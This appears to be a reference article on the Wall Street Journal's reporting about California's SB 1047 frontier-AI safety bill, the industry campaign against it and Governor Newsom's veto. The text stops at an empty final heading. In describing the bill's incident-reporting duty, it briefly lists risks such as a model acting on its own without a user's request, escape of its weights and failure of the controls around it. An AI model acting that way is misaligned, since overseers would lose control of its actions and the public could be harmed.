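# The Wall Street Journal's coverage of California's SB 1047 and later state AI safety bills

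## SB 1047 and the newspaper that covered it

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on companies that train the largest artificial intelligence models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote it. Both houses of the legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The Wall Street Journal (the Journal), a US daily newspaper owned by News Corp, reported on the fight over the bill and on the veto. Its coverage continued into 2025, when Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, and other states considered their own bills.

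A state bill could draw this much national attention partly because so much of the AI industry is in California. Bloomberg Government's *AI Regulation Battle Looms in California Despite Trump Threats* (2026) describes the state as home to many of the world's most powerful AI companies. ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* says the same of the large developers whose voluntary commitments Wiener wanted to turn into law. But the bill's definition of a developer depended on whether a company trained a model, wherever it was based.

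Congress had passed no comparable law. Fortune (2024) reported in July that attempts at federal regulation were making no progress in a presidential election year, and Fortune (2024), covering the veto in September, noted that there were still no comprehensive federal rules. Bloomberg Law's *AI startups combat California public safety bill* (2024) called the proposed guardrails the first in the nation. The bill would not apply where federal law pre-empted (overrode) it.

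### Which models and which harms

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the enrolled text that went to the governor, applied to "covered models". It was meant to cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, but its initial definition was based on the amount and cost of the computation used in training, not on capability. A model was covered if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps) and if that computation cost more than $100 million, as reasonably estimated by the developer using average cloud prices when training began.

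Computation tends to get cheaper, so a threshold in operations alone would in time have covered models that a small company could afford to train. The second condition, a $100 million floor on training cost, would have prevented this. From 2027 a state body, the Government Operations Agency, was to set the computation threshold by regulation and update it every year, but it could not change the floor, which was adjusted only for inflation. Even with a very low computation threshold, models that cost less than the floor to train would have stayed outside the law.

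A separate rule covered fine-tuning, which means training a finished model on more data to adjust its internal numbers (weights). Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, had made a new covered model and took on a developer's duties for it. Lesser changes generally produced a "covered model derivative", a term that also included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. The original developer's duties extended to derivatives, in some cases only to those it still controlled.

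The clause on fine-tuned derivatives also included the $10 million figure as a minimum. Read literally, neither that clause nor the rule for new covered models applied to a copy that someone fine-tuned for $2 million. A court might have treated such a copy as still being the original covered model, but the text is unclear on this point.

The duties all pointed at one class of outcome, "critical harm", which a covered model or derivative had to cause or "materially enable". The bill listed four kinds:

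- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight, where the same conduct by a person would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
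- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The $500 million figure applied only to the second and third kinds of harm. The definitions put no number on "mass casualties", and the fourth kind was open-ended, so the boundary was less precise than the dollar amount makes it look. The bill also excluded harm in three cases: when it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere; when the model was one component of a larger piece of software and had not materially contributed to that software's ability to do harm; and when the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had neither caused nor materially enabled it.

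### What a developer would have had to do

Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers, and write a "safety and security protocol", the safety plan at the center of the bill. The plan had to set out protections that would meet the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. The company had to make senior staff responsible for compliance, review the plan every year and publish a copy, with redactions only for public safety, trade secrets or information that other laws kept confidential. California's attorney general could demand the unredacted version.

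The plan had to describe a testing procedure in advance, including how it accounted for changes made after training and for the possibility that someone might use the model to build another dangerous one. Then, before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The developer had to keep test records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to make sure that people could trace the model's actions back to the model. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the bill prohibited both releasing the model and using it commercially inside the company.

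The shutdown requirement was narrower than the phrase "kill switch" might suggest. A developer had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown," which the bill defined as stopping the training of a covered model and stopping every covered model and derivative under the developer's control. The definition did not cover a copy that someone else had downloaded and was running on private machines. The safety plan had to describe when the developer would carry out a full shutdown, and the developer had to weigh the risk that a sudden stop would disrupt critical infrastructure.

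From 1 January 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with these requirements, and to publish a redacted copy of the audit report. It would also have had to send the attorney general an annual statement of compliance, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior, with its own assessment of the risk that its safety plan might not be enough.

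A developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general, counted from when it learned of the incident or of facts that made one reasonably likely. Four types of event qualified, even if no one was hurt, as long as they demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm: a model acting on its own without a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights, a critical failure of the controls around it, and unauthorized use to cause or enable such a harm.

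The whistleblower provisions applied more broadly than the rest of the bill. A developer could not stop employees from giving information to the attorney general or the state labor commissioner, or punish them for it, if the employees had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the bill's rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Reports of such a risk were protected even if the model was not a covered model and the company was not breaking any law. "Employee" included contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. Developers also had to run an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who raised one.

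The attorney general would have enforced SB 1047 and could have sued for damages, court orders and civil penalties. The largest penalties would have been up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for a later one. For a model just over the $100 million line, those maximums were roughly $10 million and $30 million. These penalties would have applied only where a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. If an inadequate safety plan had caused no such harm or threat, the attorney general could still have asked a court to order compliance.

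A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care was to consider the quality of its safety plan, how faithfully the developer had followed the plan, how the plan compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive. Following its plan faithfully did not give a developer a complete defense, and an accident alone did not prove a violation.

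The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computation to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down those customers' resources. A cluster counted as large if it had a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. Running at full theoretical speed, a cluster at that threshold would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. The bill also called for a plan for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster to widen access for research, though that part depended on funding from the legislature.

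### From introduction to the governor's desk

Wiener's bill entered the Senate on 7 February 2024, according to FastDemocracy's legislative tracker, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an early official summary, covered the 20 March version for a hearing on 2 April. The bill's title then had "Systems" where the final one has "Models", and the committee described a state entity that would oversee the development of powerful models. In the enrolled text, the new body is a nine-member Board of Frontier Models within the Government Operations Agency, which would approve the agency's regulations and guidance.

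The Senate passed the bill on 21 May, and Fortune reported the vote as 32 to 1. The Assembly, the lower house, then had until 31 August to act. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists amended versions from 5 June, 20 June and 3 July. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047* shows a favorable committee report on 15 August. The bill was amended again on 19 August and on 22 August, six days before the Assembly voted. An article from July or early August therefore described a bill that lawmakers would amend twice more, so a mismatch with the final wording is not in itself a mistake.

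Press reports gave the Assembly vote on 28 August as 41–9, 45–15 and 48–15. The California Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), the chamber's official record, lists by name 48 members in favor and 16 against. Seventy-seven members had answered the roll that morning, so 13 of them recorded no vote. The official record does not explain the other totals. Forty-one is a bare majority in a house of 80, which suggests that at least one reporter took the count while members were still voting, though this is only a guess.

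The Senate gave its final approval the next day. The clerks finished the enrolled text on 3 September, and the bill reached Newsom at 3 p.m. on 9 September. The law firm Pillsbury counted 38 AI bills that the legislature sent him that session. He had until 30 September to act on those still unsigned, and he took nearly all of that time with SB 1047.

### The Journal

The Journal is a national daily with a strong business readership. It runs its news and opinion pages separately, so neither its editorials nor its news stories on AI regulation are a guide to the other. In 2024 its owner, News Corp, agreed to license content from its publications to OpenAI, which urged Newsom not to sign SB 1047. Readers may fairly want to know about that agreement, but its existence is not evidence that it shaped the coverage.

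Most Journal articles are behind a paywall, and much of this coverage circulates as excerpts and summaries on other sites. One site reproduces four opening paragraphs of *AI companies fight to stop California safety rules*, the Journal's article on the industry campaign against SB 1047, and refers readers to the newspaper for the rest. Other articles can be read for free only as a sentence in someone else's work. Semafor's *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, for instance, has one sentence on a Journal report that cybersecurity experts were worried about a Republican-led push in Congress to block state AI regulation. These fragments can establish that the Journal reported something, but a point missing from them may still appear in the full article.

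## How the Journal described the bill and the companies' positions

On 7 August 2024 the Journal published *AI companies fight to stop California safety rules*, by its reporter Preetika Rana. SB 1047 had passed the Senate and was eight days from a hearing in the Assembly's appropriations committee that would decide whether it advanced. The business news site PYMNTS summarized the article in *AI Sector Takes Aim at California Safety Bill*, which covers more of it than the reposted excerpt does, mostly in paraphrase.

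The Journal opened by describing California as "ground zero" in the fight over AI regulation, with startups and tech giants "rallying to kill" the bill. Some weeks earlier, in mid-July, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) had already described "frantic pushback" from across the industry.

The companies' positions, as PYMNTS relayed them from the article, varied more than the headline suggested. Meta and OpenAI had raised concerns, while Google, Anthropic and Microsoft had proposed extensive revisions. A company that asks for revisions may be trying to defeat a bill or to make it tolerable, and it can be hard to tell which for months. According to PYMNTS, the industry's general complaints were that the requirements were too vague and that regulation should come from the federal government.

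Luther Lowe, head of public policy at the startup accelerator Y Combinator, told the Journal that the bill would have "a chilling effect on innovation in California" if it took effect as written. Wiener said he was talking to the industry and was open to changes, but that some people in tech were "opposed to any and all forms of regulation", even something "reasonable and light-touch". His remark fits opponents who wanted no bill at all better than it fits the companies that had sent him revisions.

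### One harm out of four

In the excerpt, the Journal wrote that the bill aimed to reduce the risk of "catastrophic harm", which the paper defined as "cyberattacks that cause at least $500 million in damage or mass casualties". The bill's term was "critical harm", a minor difference, since the Assembly's own analysts also wrote of "catastrophic harms". The definition is a bigger problem because cyberattacks on critical infrastructure were only one of the bill's four kinds of harm, alongside weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes by a model acting with little human oversight, and other harms of comparable gravity.

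The bill's many amendments do not explain the difference. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, listed the same four categories, with some differences in wording. So did the California Legislature's enrolled text at the end of August. Three of the categories are very unlikely to have been removed and restored between those dates.

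On a more generous reading, the Journal's sentence treats "mass casualties" as a separate harm from expensive cyberattacks, so a biological weapon would count. PYMNTS read it differently, writing of cyberattacks "that result in mass casualties". Even the generous reading leaves out the open-ended fourth category and a model that does $500 million of damage through some other crime.

Calling the bill a cybersecurity measure would leave out much of the case for it. In its account of the supporters' arguments, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) quoted Anthropic's warning that its work with biodefense and cyber experts pointed to a potential for serious misuse.

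### Whether GPT-4 was covered

PYMNTS also relayed a claim about GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in 2023. It described the covered models as those that passed a computing threshold and cost more than $100 million to train, and added, "That includes OpenAI's GPT-4." Three weeks after the Journal's article, the Associated Press reported instead that no current model had reached the threshold, in a story that ABC News ran as *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*.

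The Assembly privacy committee's estimate supports the Associated Press's account. The bill covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that computation cost more than $100 million. In June, the committee estimated that the most advanced models of the day had used "roughly a tenth" of the required computation, or about 10^25 operations. It used GPT-4 as its example and judged it unlikely, though possible, that the model could cause a critical harm. By this estimate, GPT-4 fell below the computation threshold, so the bill would not have covered it whatever its training cost.

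The committee's figure is a rough, round number for a group of models, which the committee took from a post about Meta's Llama 3 by the investment firm Factorial Funds. But the bill would have covered GPT-4 only if the figure were about ten times too low. The fine-tuning rule could not have covered GPT-4 either, because it applied only to models built from one that was already covered. The June and final texts had the same two thresholds for newly trained models.

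The Associated Press reached the right conclusion but misstated the rule, writing of systems that need "more than $100 million in data" when the bill counted the cost of computation. CalMatters (2024), a nonprofit that covers California politics, gave only the cost part of the test. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* described systems that cost more than $100 million "or" needed a certain amount of computing power. Under that wording, any model that cost enough would be covered, however little computation it had used, and a reader could easily conclude that the bill applied to GPT-4.

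The mistake may be PYMNTS's rather than the Journal's. PYMNTS's sentence continues "although any company doing business in California would need to comply", and the "although" does not follow from anything before it. The sentence seems to condense two or three of the Journal's. The Journal may have mentioned GPT-4 only to give a sense of scale, or named OpenAI as an example of a company that would have to comply. The excerpt of the Journal's article ends before this passage, so it does not show which publication made the error. The excerpt does include the narrow definition of harm in the Journal's own wording.

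If the bill covered GPT-4, it would put new duties on a product people were already using, but if it started at ten times GPT-4's computation, it would apply only to models nobody was known to have built. Supporters presented this focus on future models as a sign of restraint, while opponents criticized it. Todd O'Boyle of the Chamber of Progress, a group funded by tech companies, told the Associated Press that the bill had more in common with *Blade Runner* or *The Terminator* than with the real world.

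Wiener responded to such criticism by saying that if opponents really thought the risks were fake, "the bill should present no issue whatsoever". But a developer of a covered model would have had to pay for a safety plan, tests and a yearly audit whether or not the danger was real.

### OpenAI

On 21 August, two weeks after the Journal listed OpenAI among the companies with concerns, OpenAI sent Wiener's office a letter opposing the bill, which Bloomberg News obtained. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says California’s AI Safety Bill Will Hurt Innovation* (2024), the company argued that the bill would hurt innovation, that it could have "broad and significant" effects on US competitiveness, and that the federal government should make rules of this kind. Fortune (2024) reported on 26 August that OpenAI also said companies might leave California and separate state laws would create a confusing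 patchwork.

Wiener called the threat to leave a "tired argument", because the bill would also apply to companies elsewhere that offered their services to Californians. In July he had told an audience at Y Combinator that when California passed its privacy law in 2018, people in tech predicted that everyone would leave, and "that did not happen". His reply is a good answer to the idea that a company could escape the law by moving its head office, but a weaker one to the claim that the law would slow development wherever the companies were.

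Few people disputed that a single national standard would be simpler for companies to follow than fifty state ones, but this argument for federal rules depended on Congress passing them. Wiener told the startup founders that he had no confidence that Washington would act. He also noted that the Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. Until Congress passed a law, leaving the matter to it meant relying on the companies' voluntary commitments.

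Wiener also liked to cite those commitments in defense of the bill. The chief executives of Meta, Google and OpenAI had all "volunteered to testing", he said in a report carried by the NZ Herald, "and that's what this bill asks them to do". The companies had promised to test, but the bill would also have made them liable. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, thought this was the real reason for the resistance, saying that "liability is alien to tech".

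Some of OpenAI's former staff disagreed with the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit in 2024, told CalMatters that the bill would have prevented a safety violation he said he saw in 2022, or would have led an employee to report it promptly. He said Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India early access to an OpenAI model without approval. It is doubtful that the bill would have done either. A model from 2022 would almost certainly have been below the computing threshold, so the testing duties would not have applied to it. The whistleblower rules bound only developers of covered models and their contractors, and OpenAI probably had not yet developed a covered model. OpenAI responded that its own policy protected employees who raised concerns.

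On 9 September at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter asking Newsom to approve the bill. OpenAI itself again warned against "a patchwork of state rules" in a later letter to Newsom, quoted in *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that had backed SB 1047.

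### Anthropic

Anthropic, a San Francisco company that competes with OpenAI and presents itself as focused on safety, moved the other way. Before the August amendments, news reports described its position in three ways. PYMNTS, summarizing the Journal article, said Anthropic had proposed extensive revisions. The NZ Herald reported that, to the surprise of many observers, the company "opposed the bill in its current form". The Markup wrote that it would support the bill if lawmakers made a number of changes. The three descriptions are compatible, but each on its own would have given readers a rather different idea of the company.

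It wanted companies to control their own safety testing, with government involved only after real harm. It objected to the attorney general's power to sue for negligence even if no disaster had happened, Fortune reported. It also wanted to drop the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office that would have reviewed developers' certifications and accredited their auditors. Wiener had already said he was willing to give up the division.

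In mid-August he did, in amendments that also removed the penalty of perjury and limited the attorney general's power to sue. The amendments changed the legal standard too. The June text required a safety plan to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, while the final text required "reasonable care" to avoid doing so. This replaced something close to a promise about the result with a standard for how the developer behaves. Critics had complained that companies would have to promise in law that their models were safe, a complaint that had more force against the June wording. According to the Carnegie Endowment, supporters pointed out that reasonable care echoed existing law.

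Anthropic did not get everything it had asked for. The final bill still required plans, tests and audits before anything went wrong, and the attorney general could still ask a court to enforce them. Even so, Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain of this and parts of the bill still seemed concerning or ambiguous.

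News organizations then described the letter differently. The Associated Press wrote that Anthropic supported the bill, while the *Los Angeles Times* noted in *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) that the letter did not endorse it. The *Los Angeles Times* was closer to what Amodei wrote. He judged the bill favorably but stated doubts, and he did not ask Newsom to sign it.

### Meta, Google and Microsoft

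Meta objected to the bill's effect on open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Its own open-source models, the Llama family, had been downloaded more than 300 million times. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, wrote to Wiener in June that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California" and discourage open-source releases. Meta feared that developers would be held responsible for everything other people did with their models.

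Supporters replied that the bill applied to very few developers and that the shutdown duty did not extend to copies outside a developer's control. The Assembly privacy committee had rewritten the shutdown clause in June partly to settle the second point. The committee wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy" because the models people downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

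The committee did concede a problem with the bill's treatment of fine-tuning, though. Under the June text, the original developer stayed responsible for a modified copy until someone had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computation that made a model covered. Far less fine-tuning can change how a model behaves, and the committee cited OpenAI's guidance that changes begin after 50 to 100 training examples, or about 200,000 tokens (the fragments of words that a model processes). According to leaked figures, which the committee treated as only roughly reliable, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. Someone else could therefore alter a model substantially while its original developer was still responsible for it, and the committee wrote that it was "not clear" how a developer could guarantee safety across that range.

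This was Meta's best argument, and it came from analysts who favored the bill. By late August, supporters said that amendments had largely resolved the concerns about open source. They were partly right, because the bill now required developers to take reasonable care instead of giving an assurance. But the final text still did not make clear who was responsible for a copy that someone had fine-tuned cheaply. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the data company Databricks, predicted that open models from abroad, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year if the bill passed, but it was vetoed, so his prediction went untested.

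Google's letter to lawmakers was harsher than the phrase "extensive revisions" suggests. Google claimed that the bill would make California one of the "least favorable jurisdictions" anywhere for building and releasing AI, though a company can hold that view and still propose amendments. By the Assembly vote, the Associated Press counted Google, Meta and OpenAI as opponents. Microsoft also sent lawmakers a lengthy letter. The Markup noted that Meta, Microsoft and Google said little in their letters about the whistleblower protections.

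### The investors

Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm co-founded by Marc Andreessen, appears in neither the excerpt nor PYMNTS's summary, though the full article may well discuss it. The firm's opposition was public by then. Anjney Midha, a partner there, had argued in a *Financial Times* opinion piece on 25 July that the bill undermined the AI sector's achievements, and Fortune (2024) named Marc Andreessen among the opponents on 27 August. Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, summarized critics as saying that the bill used liability to keep companies in check but gave them only vague rules to follow.

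In response, Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute told Pluribus News that venture capital tends toward "gambling in favor of major profit at the expense of potential risk". That motive may help explain why investors fought so hard, but it does not show that the rules were clear. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece written after the veto, reported that the firm had hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of Newsom, as a lobbyist. It also argued that Newsom thought alienating the bill's powerful opponents would hurt him too much.

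Y Combinator circulated a letter that went further than Lowe's remark to the Journal. Signed by more than 130 startup founders, it warned that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech" and that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener disputed the second claim, and the bill's text supported him. The threat of jail came from the perjury provision, which applied to developers who lied to the state about a model's design or testing, not to those who failed to foresee a misuse. The amendments removed the provision anyway, less than two weeks after Lowe had objected to the bill "as written".

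### Musk's endorsement

Elon Musk, whose company xAI also trained large models, announced his support for the bill on 26 August. He called it "a tough call" but said California "should probably pass the SB 1047 AI safety bill". He explained that he had argued for more than 20 years that governments should regulate AI as they do any other product that is a potential risk to the public.

Musk's endorsement made it even harder to describe the fight as the tech industry against the state. He was now on the same side as labor groups and the National Organization for Women, while Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic former speaker of the House, shared a position with Andreessen, who supported Donald Trump. When the bill cleared the legislature three days later, Senator Scott Wiener's office called it "a light touch, commonsense measure", much as he had described it to the Journal at the start of the month.

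## How the Journal explained Newsom's veto

The Journal reported Newsom's veto on Sunday, 29 September 2024, the day he issued it. Two excerpts from its coverage give different accounts of his reason.

The longer excerpt appears in *Newsom vetoes AI bill*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. In it, the Journal cited "a person with knowledge of his thinking" who said Newsom had rejected the bill because it applied only to the biggest and most expensive models and left others unregulated. The same person said that smaller models could be just as problematic, that Newsom would prefer a framework covering all models, and that he hoped to work with researchers and other experts on new legislation the next year.

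Larks (2024) quoted a different passage from the Journal in *Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers worry about AI risk. In this version, the Journal cited Newsom's veto message instead of an unnamed person. The stated objection was now that the bill covered only the biggest models and ignored whether they were used in high-risk situations. The Journal added that small models sometimes handle critical decisions and sensitive data, as in electrical grids and medical records, while bigger ones may do low-risk work such as customer service.

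### One article, rewritten

The two excerpts are almost certainly versions of one article. Their explanations of the veto begin with the same 20 words, including "the Democrat" for Newsom, and diverge only where the source changes. In both, the next sentence begins "Smaller models". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, quoted the version based on the veto message and credited it to Journal reporters Ben Fritz and Preetika Rana. The other excerpt has no byline, and newspapers sometimes reuse a sentence in a second article, so the match is not quite proof.

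The anonymous version probably came first, since reporters have little need for an unnamed source once the governor has given his reasons in a signed letter. Reuters' coverage changed in the same way. Dugar (2024), in *California's Gov. Newsom vetoes controversial AI safety bill, WSJ reports*, cited the Journal's unnamed source in a two-paragraph item, while Reuters' *California governor vetoes contentious AI safety bill* (2024) quoted the message directly. Larks's post is time-stamped 12:06 a.m. on 30 September. If that is Universal Time, it was just after 5 p.m. in California on the day of the veto, and the Journal had rewritten its explanation within hours.

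The rewrite changed the reported objection to the bill as well as the sourcing. A governor who objects that a bill leaves small models unregulated seems to want a broader bill, but one who objects that it ignores how people use a model might want a law that covers some small models and exempts some large ones.

### The veto message

Newsom (2024) made both objections in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. On size, he wrote that smaller, specialized models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered. The Journal reported this correctly in both versions. But Newsom did not ask for rules on every model, so the unnamed person went further than the message by talking about a framework for all of them.

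Newsom's objection had some basis in the bill, because the $100 million floor would have exempted cheaper models, however dangerous they proved. But that is a better reason to write a second law for cheaper models than to have no law for expensive ones.

Newsom complained that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. The later version of the Journal's article included this point, along with examples that are not in his veto message: electrical grids, medical records and customer service. The Journal did not attribute the examples to Newsom, but someone reading quickly could easily take them for his.

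Mowshowitz replied that the bill did not restrict a model's functions and dealt only with whether it was safe to release. He was mostly right about the text. A shop that used a covered model to answer customers' questions would have had no duties as a user. But the company that trained the model would have had to meet the full standard even if it planned only modest uses for it, so this part of Newsom's complaint is valid.

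Headlines and critics most often repeated Newsom's phrase "false sense of security". He feared that people would think the state had AI under control when it was monitoring only the largest models. He offered no evidence for this prediction about public opinion. Neither excerpt from the Journal contains the phrase, though the full article may.

Newsom asked the bill's supporters for evidence, writing that any California law had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". He pointed to guidance that the federal US AI Safety Institute was developing and to risk analyses by his own agencies. Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked such a basis "patently absurd". The bill's thresholds were a rough proxy for danger, but its testing requirements would have produced some of the evidence Newsom wanted, and the state had few other ways to get it.

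Newsom vetoed the bill, but he sided with Wiener in rejecting OpenAI's argument that such rules should be left to Washington. He wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. The longer excerpt from the Journal is consistent with this, since it mentions both the lack of progress in Washington and Newsom's hope for new legislation.

### What an unnamed source can establish

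The Journal's "person with knowledge of his thinking" was probably an aide or someone an aide had briefed. The source told reporters about the decision early and gave details that were later confirmed. Newsom's veto message included the objection about size, and he announced the same day that he was enlisting experts.

The person could not establish that this reason decided the matter. Someone close to a governor knows what the governor says in private, but may also have been asked to pass on the version the office prefers. If the source worked for Newsom, both accounts came from his office, and their agreement adds little. The signed message is the best possible evidence of what Newsom said his reason was, but it can't establish that the reason was decisive either.

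The Journal attributed its explanation of the veto both times, as did the shortest versions that other outlets passed along. The headline on Techmeme, a site that collects technology news, put the word "source" before the explanation (*California Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill SB 1047*, 2024).

### The dispute over the reason

Many of the bill's supporters did not believe the explanation. Kelsey Piper, a journalist who writes about AI, asked whether "one single person in the state of California" thought it was the real one. She thought there were reasonable arguments against the bill, but that this was not one of them, because there were good reasons to treat the most expensive models differently, such as keeping costs low for startups. She said Newsom was "in the pocket of lobbyists" and would have vetoed a more comprehensive bill too.

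Mowshowitz, who quoted Piper, made the same case at length. He argued that a lower size threshold, or none, would have made a veto more likely. He also pointed out that Newsom was objecting that the bill did not cover small models, when only weeks earlier he had warned of its "chilling effect", which Mowshowitz took to be a worry about small companies. Mowshowitz thought Newsom had really vetoed the bill because of some mix of concern for the industry, successful lobbying and his own presidential ambitions.

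The point about a broader bill is hard to rebut. A bill that covered small models would have brought in thousands of startups and researchers, and opposition was already fierce to SB 1047, which covered none of them. The "chilling effect" is weaker evidence of a hidden motive, because Newsom's message openly warned of "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". A person can also consistently believe that a law burdens models it should leave alone and misses others it should cover.

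Some of the disbelief responded to a shortened version of what Newsom wrote. The Center for AI Safety, whose sister group had co-sponsored the bill, summed up his position in *AI Safety Newsletter #42* as "not comprehensive enough", much as the Journal's unnamed source had, before quoting his point about high-risk uses. By the next morning Daniel Friedrich, commenting on Larks's post, had noticed that the full message did not fit the idea that Newsom found the bill too weak. Mowshowitz, who had annotated the whole message, did separate the two arguments, calling the one about small models nonsense and the one about regulating uses merely wrong.

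His practical objection to the second was that rules about use would come too late to prevent a catastrophe. Once a capable model is available, people will use it for whatever it can do, and if its developer has released the weights, nobody can take it back. The journalist Timothy B. Lee defended such rules, arguing that safety is not a property of a model by itself. According to Mowshowitz, Lee accepted that they could be far more onerous than SB 1047.

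In *Sad times for AI safety*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called Newsom's explanation "disingenuous" and wrote that nobody on either side took it seriously. That was an exaggeration, since an essay from AEI, a free-market think tank, treated Newsom's point about high-risk uses as agreement with its own view that the bill was like penalizing carmakers for accidents involving their vehicles.

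Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who had criticized the bill for months, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* that Newsom meant what his veto message said about regulating AI further. He noted that Newsom had, by his own count, signed 17 other AI bills from that session. But Ball welcomed the veto because he thought the bill was "biting off more than it could chew", which is nearly the opposite of the complaint that it covered too little.

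Ball also disliked where Newsom seemed to be heading. Lawmakers tend to define "high stakes" so broadly that it covers most of the economy, he wrote, and official definitions of critical infrastructure already include casinos and ballparks. An order Newsom had issued required companies seeking California state contracts to document all their uses of generative AI. Although Ball was the reader most willing to believe Newsom about the future, he endorsed neither of Newsom's main arguments against the bill. He would rather have split SB 1047 into smaller pieces and debated audits, whistleblower protection and transparency one at a time.

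### What Newsom's office did while the bill was moving

Newsom had most of a year to ask for a broader bill if he wanted one. Scott Wiener told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that the governor's office had not engaged with his office as the bill went through the legislature. In KQED's *California Blinks*, Wiener also listed people Newsom did meet, including Andreessen Horowitz, the large tech companies and several Stanford professors who opposed the bill. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener said he would have welcomed the governor's input "when there was time to make changes to the bill".

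This is one side's account, but it is specific about events and is evidence against the idea that a wider scope would have won Newsom's signature. It is not conclusive. Governors often keep their distance from a bill until it reaches them, and Ball said in *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*, a podcast from the legal site Lawfare (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), that Wiener's coalition had shown little willingness to change the bill's core provisions until the very end.

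Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying the state in the first half of 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). That sum covered dozens of other policies as well as SB 1047, and the period ended more than two months before the bill reached Newsom's desk, so it is little evidence of lobbying in September. KQED reported that industry insiders on both sides, members of Congress and Hollywood celebrities lobbied his office heavily that month.

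The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* reports that more than 125 actors, producers and musicians signed a letter asking Newsom to approve the bill, while the Chamber of Progress released an AI-generated rock song urging a veto. It also quotes Newsom telling the newspaper earlier in September that with a bill like this, "it depends on who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they were. He did not say who that person was. He may have been joking, but the remark is the closest he came on record to saying that lobbying could decide the question.

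Any explanation beyond this is inference about Newsom's motives, though some of it is well informed. In *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024), Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, said she thought Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill with so much organized local opposition, especially from the industry behind the biggest swings in the state's income tax revenue. A spokesperson for Newsom responded by citing the AI bills he had signed, including ones on political deepfakes and performers' rights. That fairly answers the charge that he would regulate nothing, but those bills required much less than SB 1047 of the companies that train the largest models.

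Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, offered KQED a less cynical guess. He suggested that few people in Sacramento could judge how the bill would affect the industry, and that a veto may have seemed safer with so many people calling the bill dangerous. If so, the lobbying worked by making Newsom unsure, and he could have meant most of what he wrote. No public evidence rules that out, or shows that a particular company or donor changed his mind.

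The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in both houses, though the Los Angeles Times said that would be unusual. An override needed 54 votes in the Assembly, where the bill had passed with 48.

### The expert group

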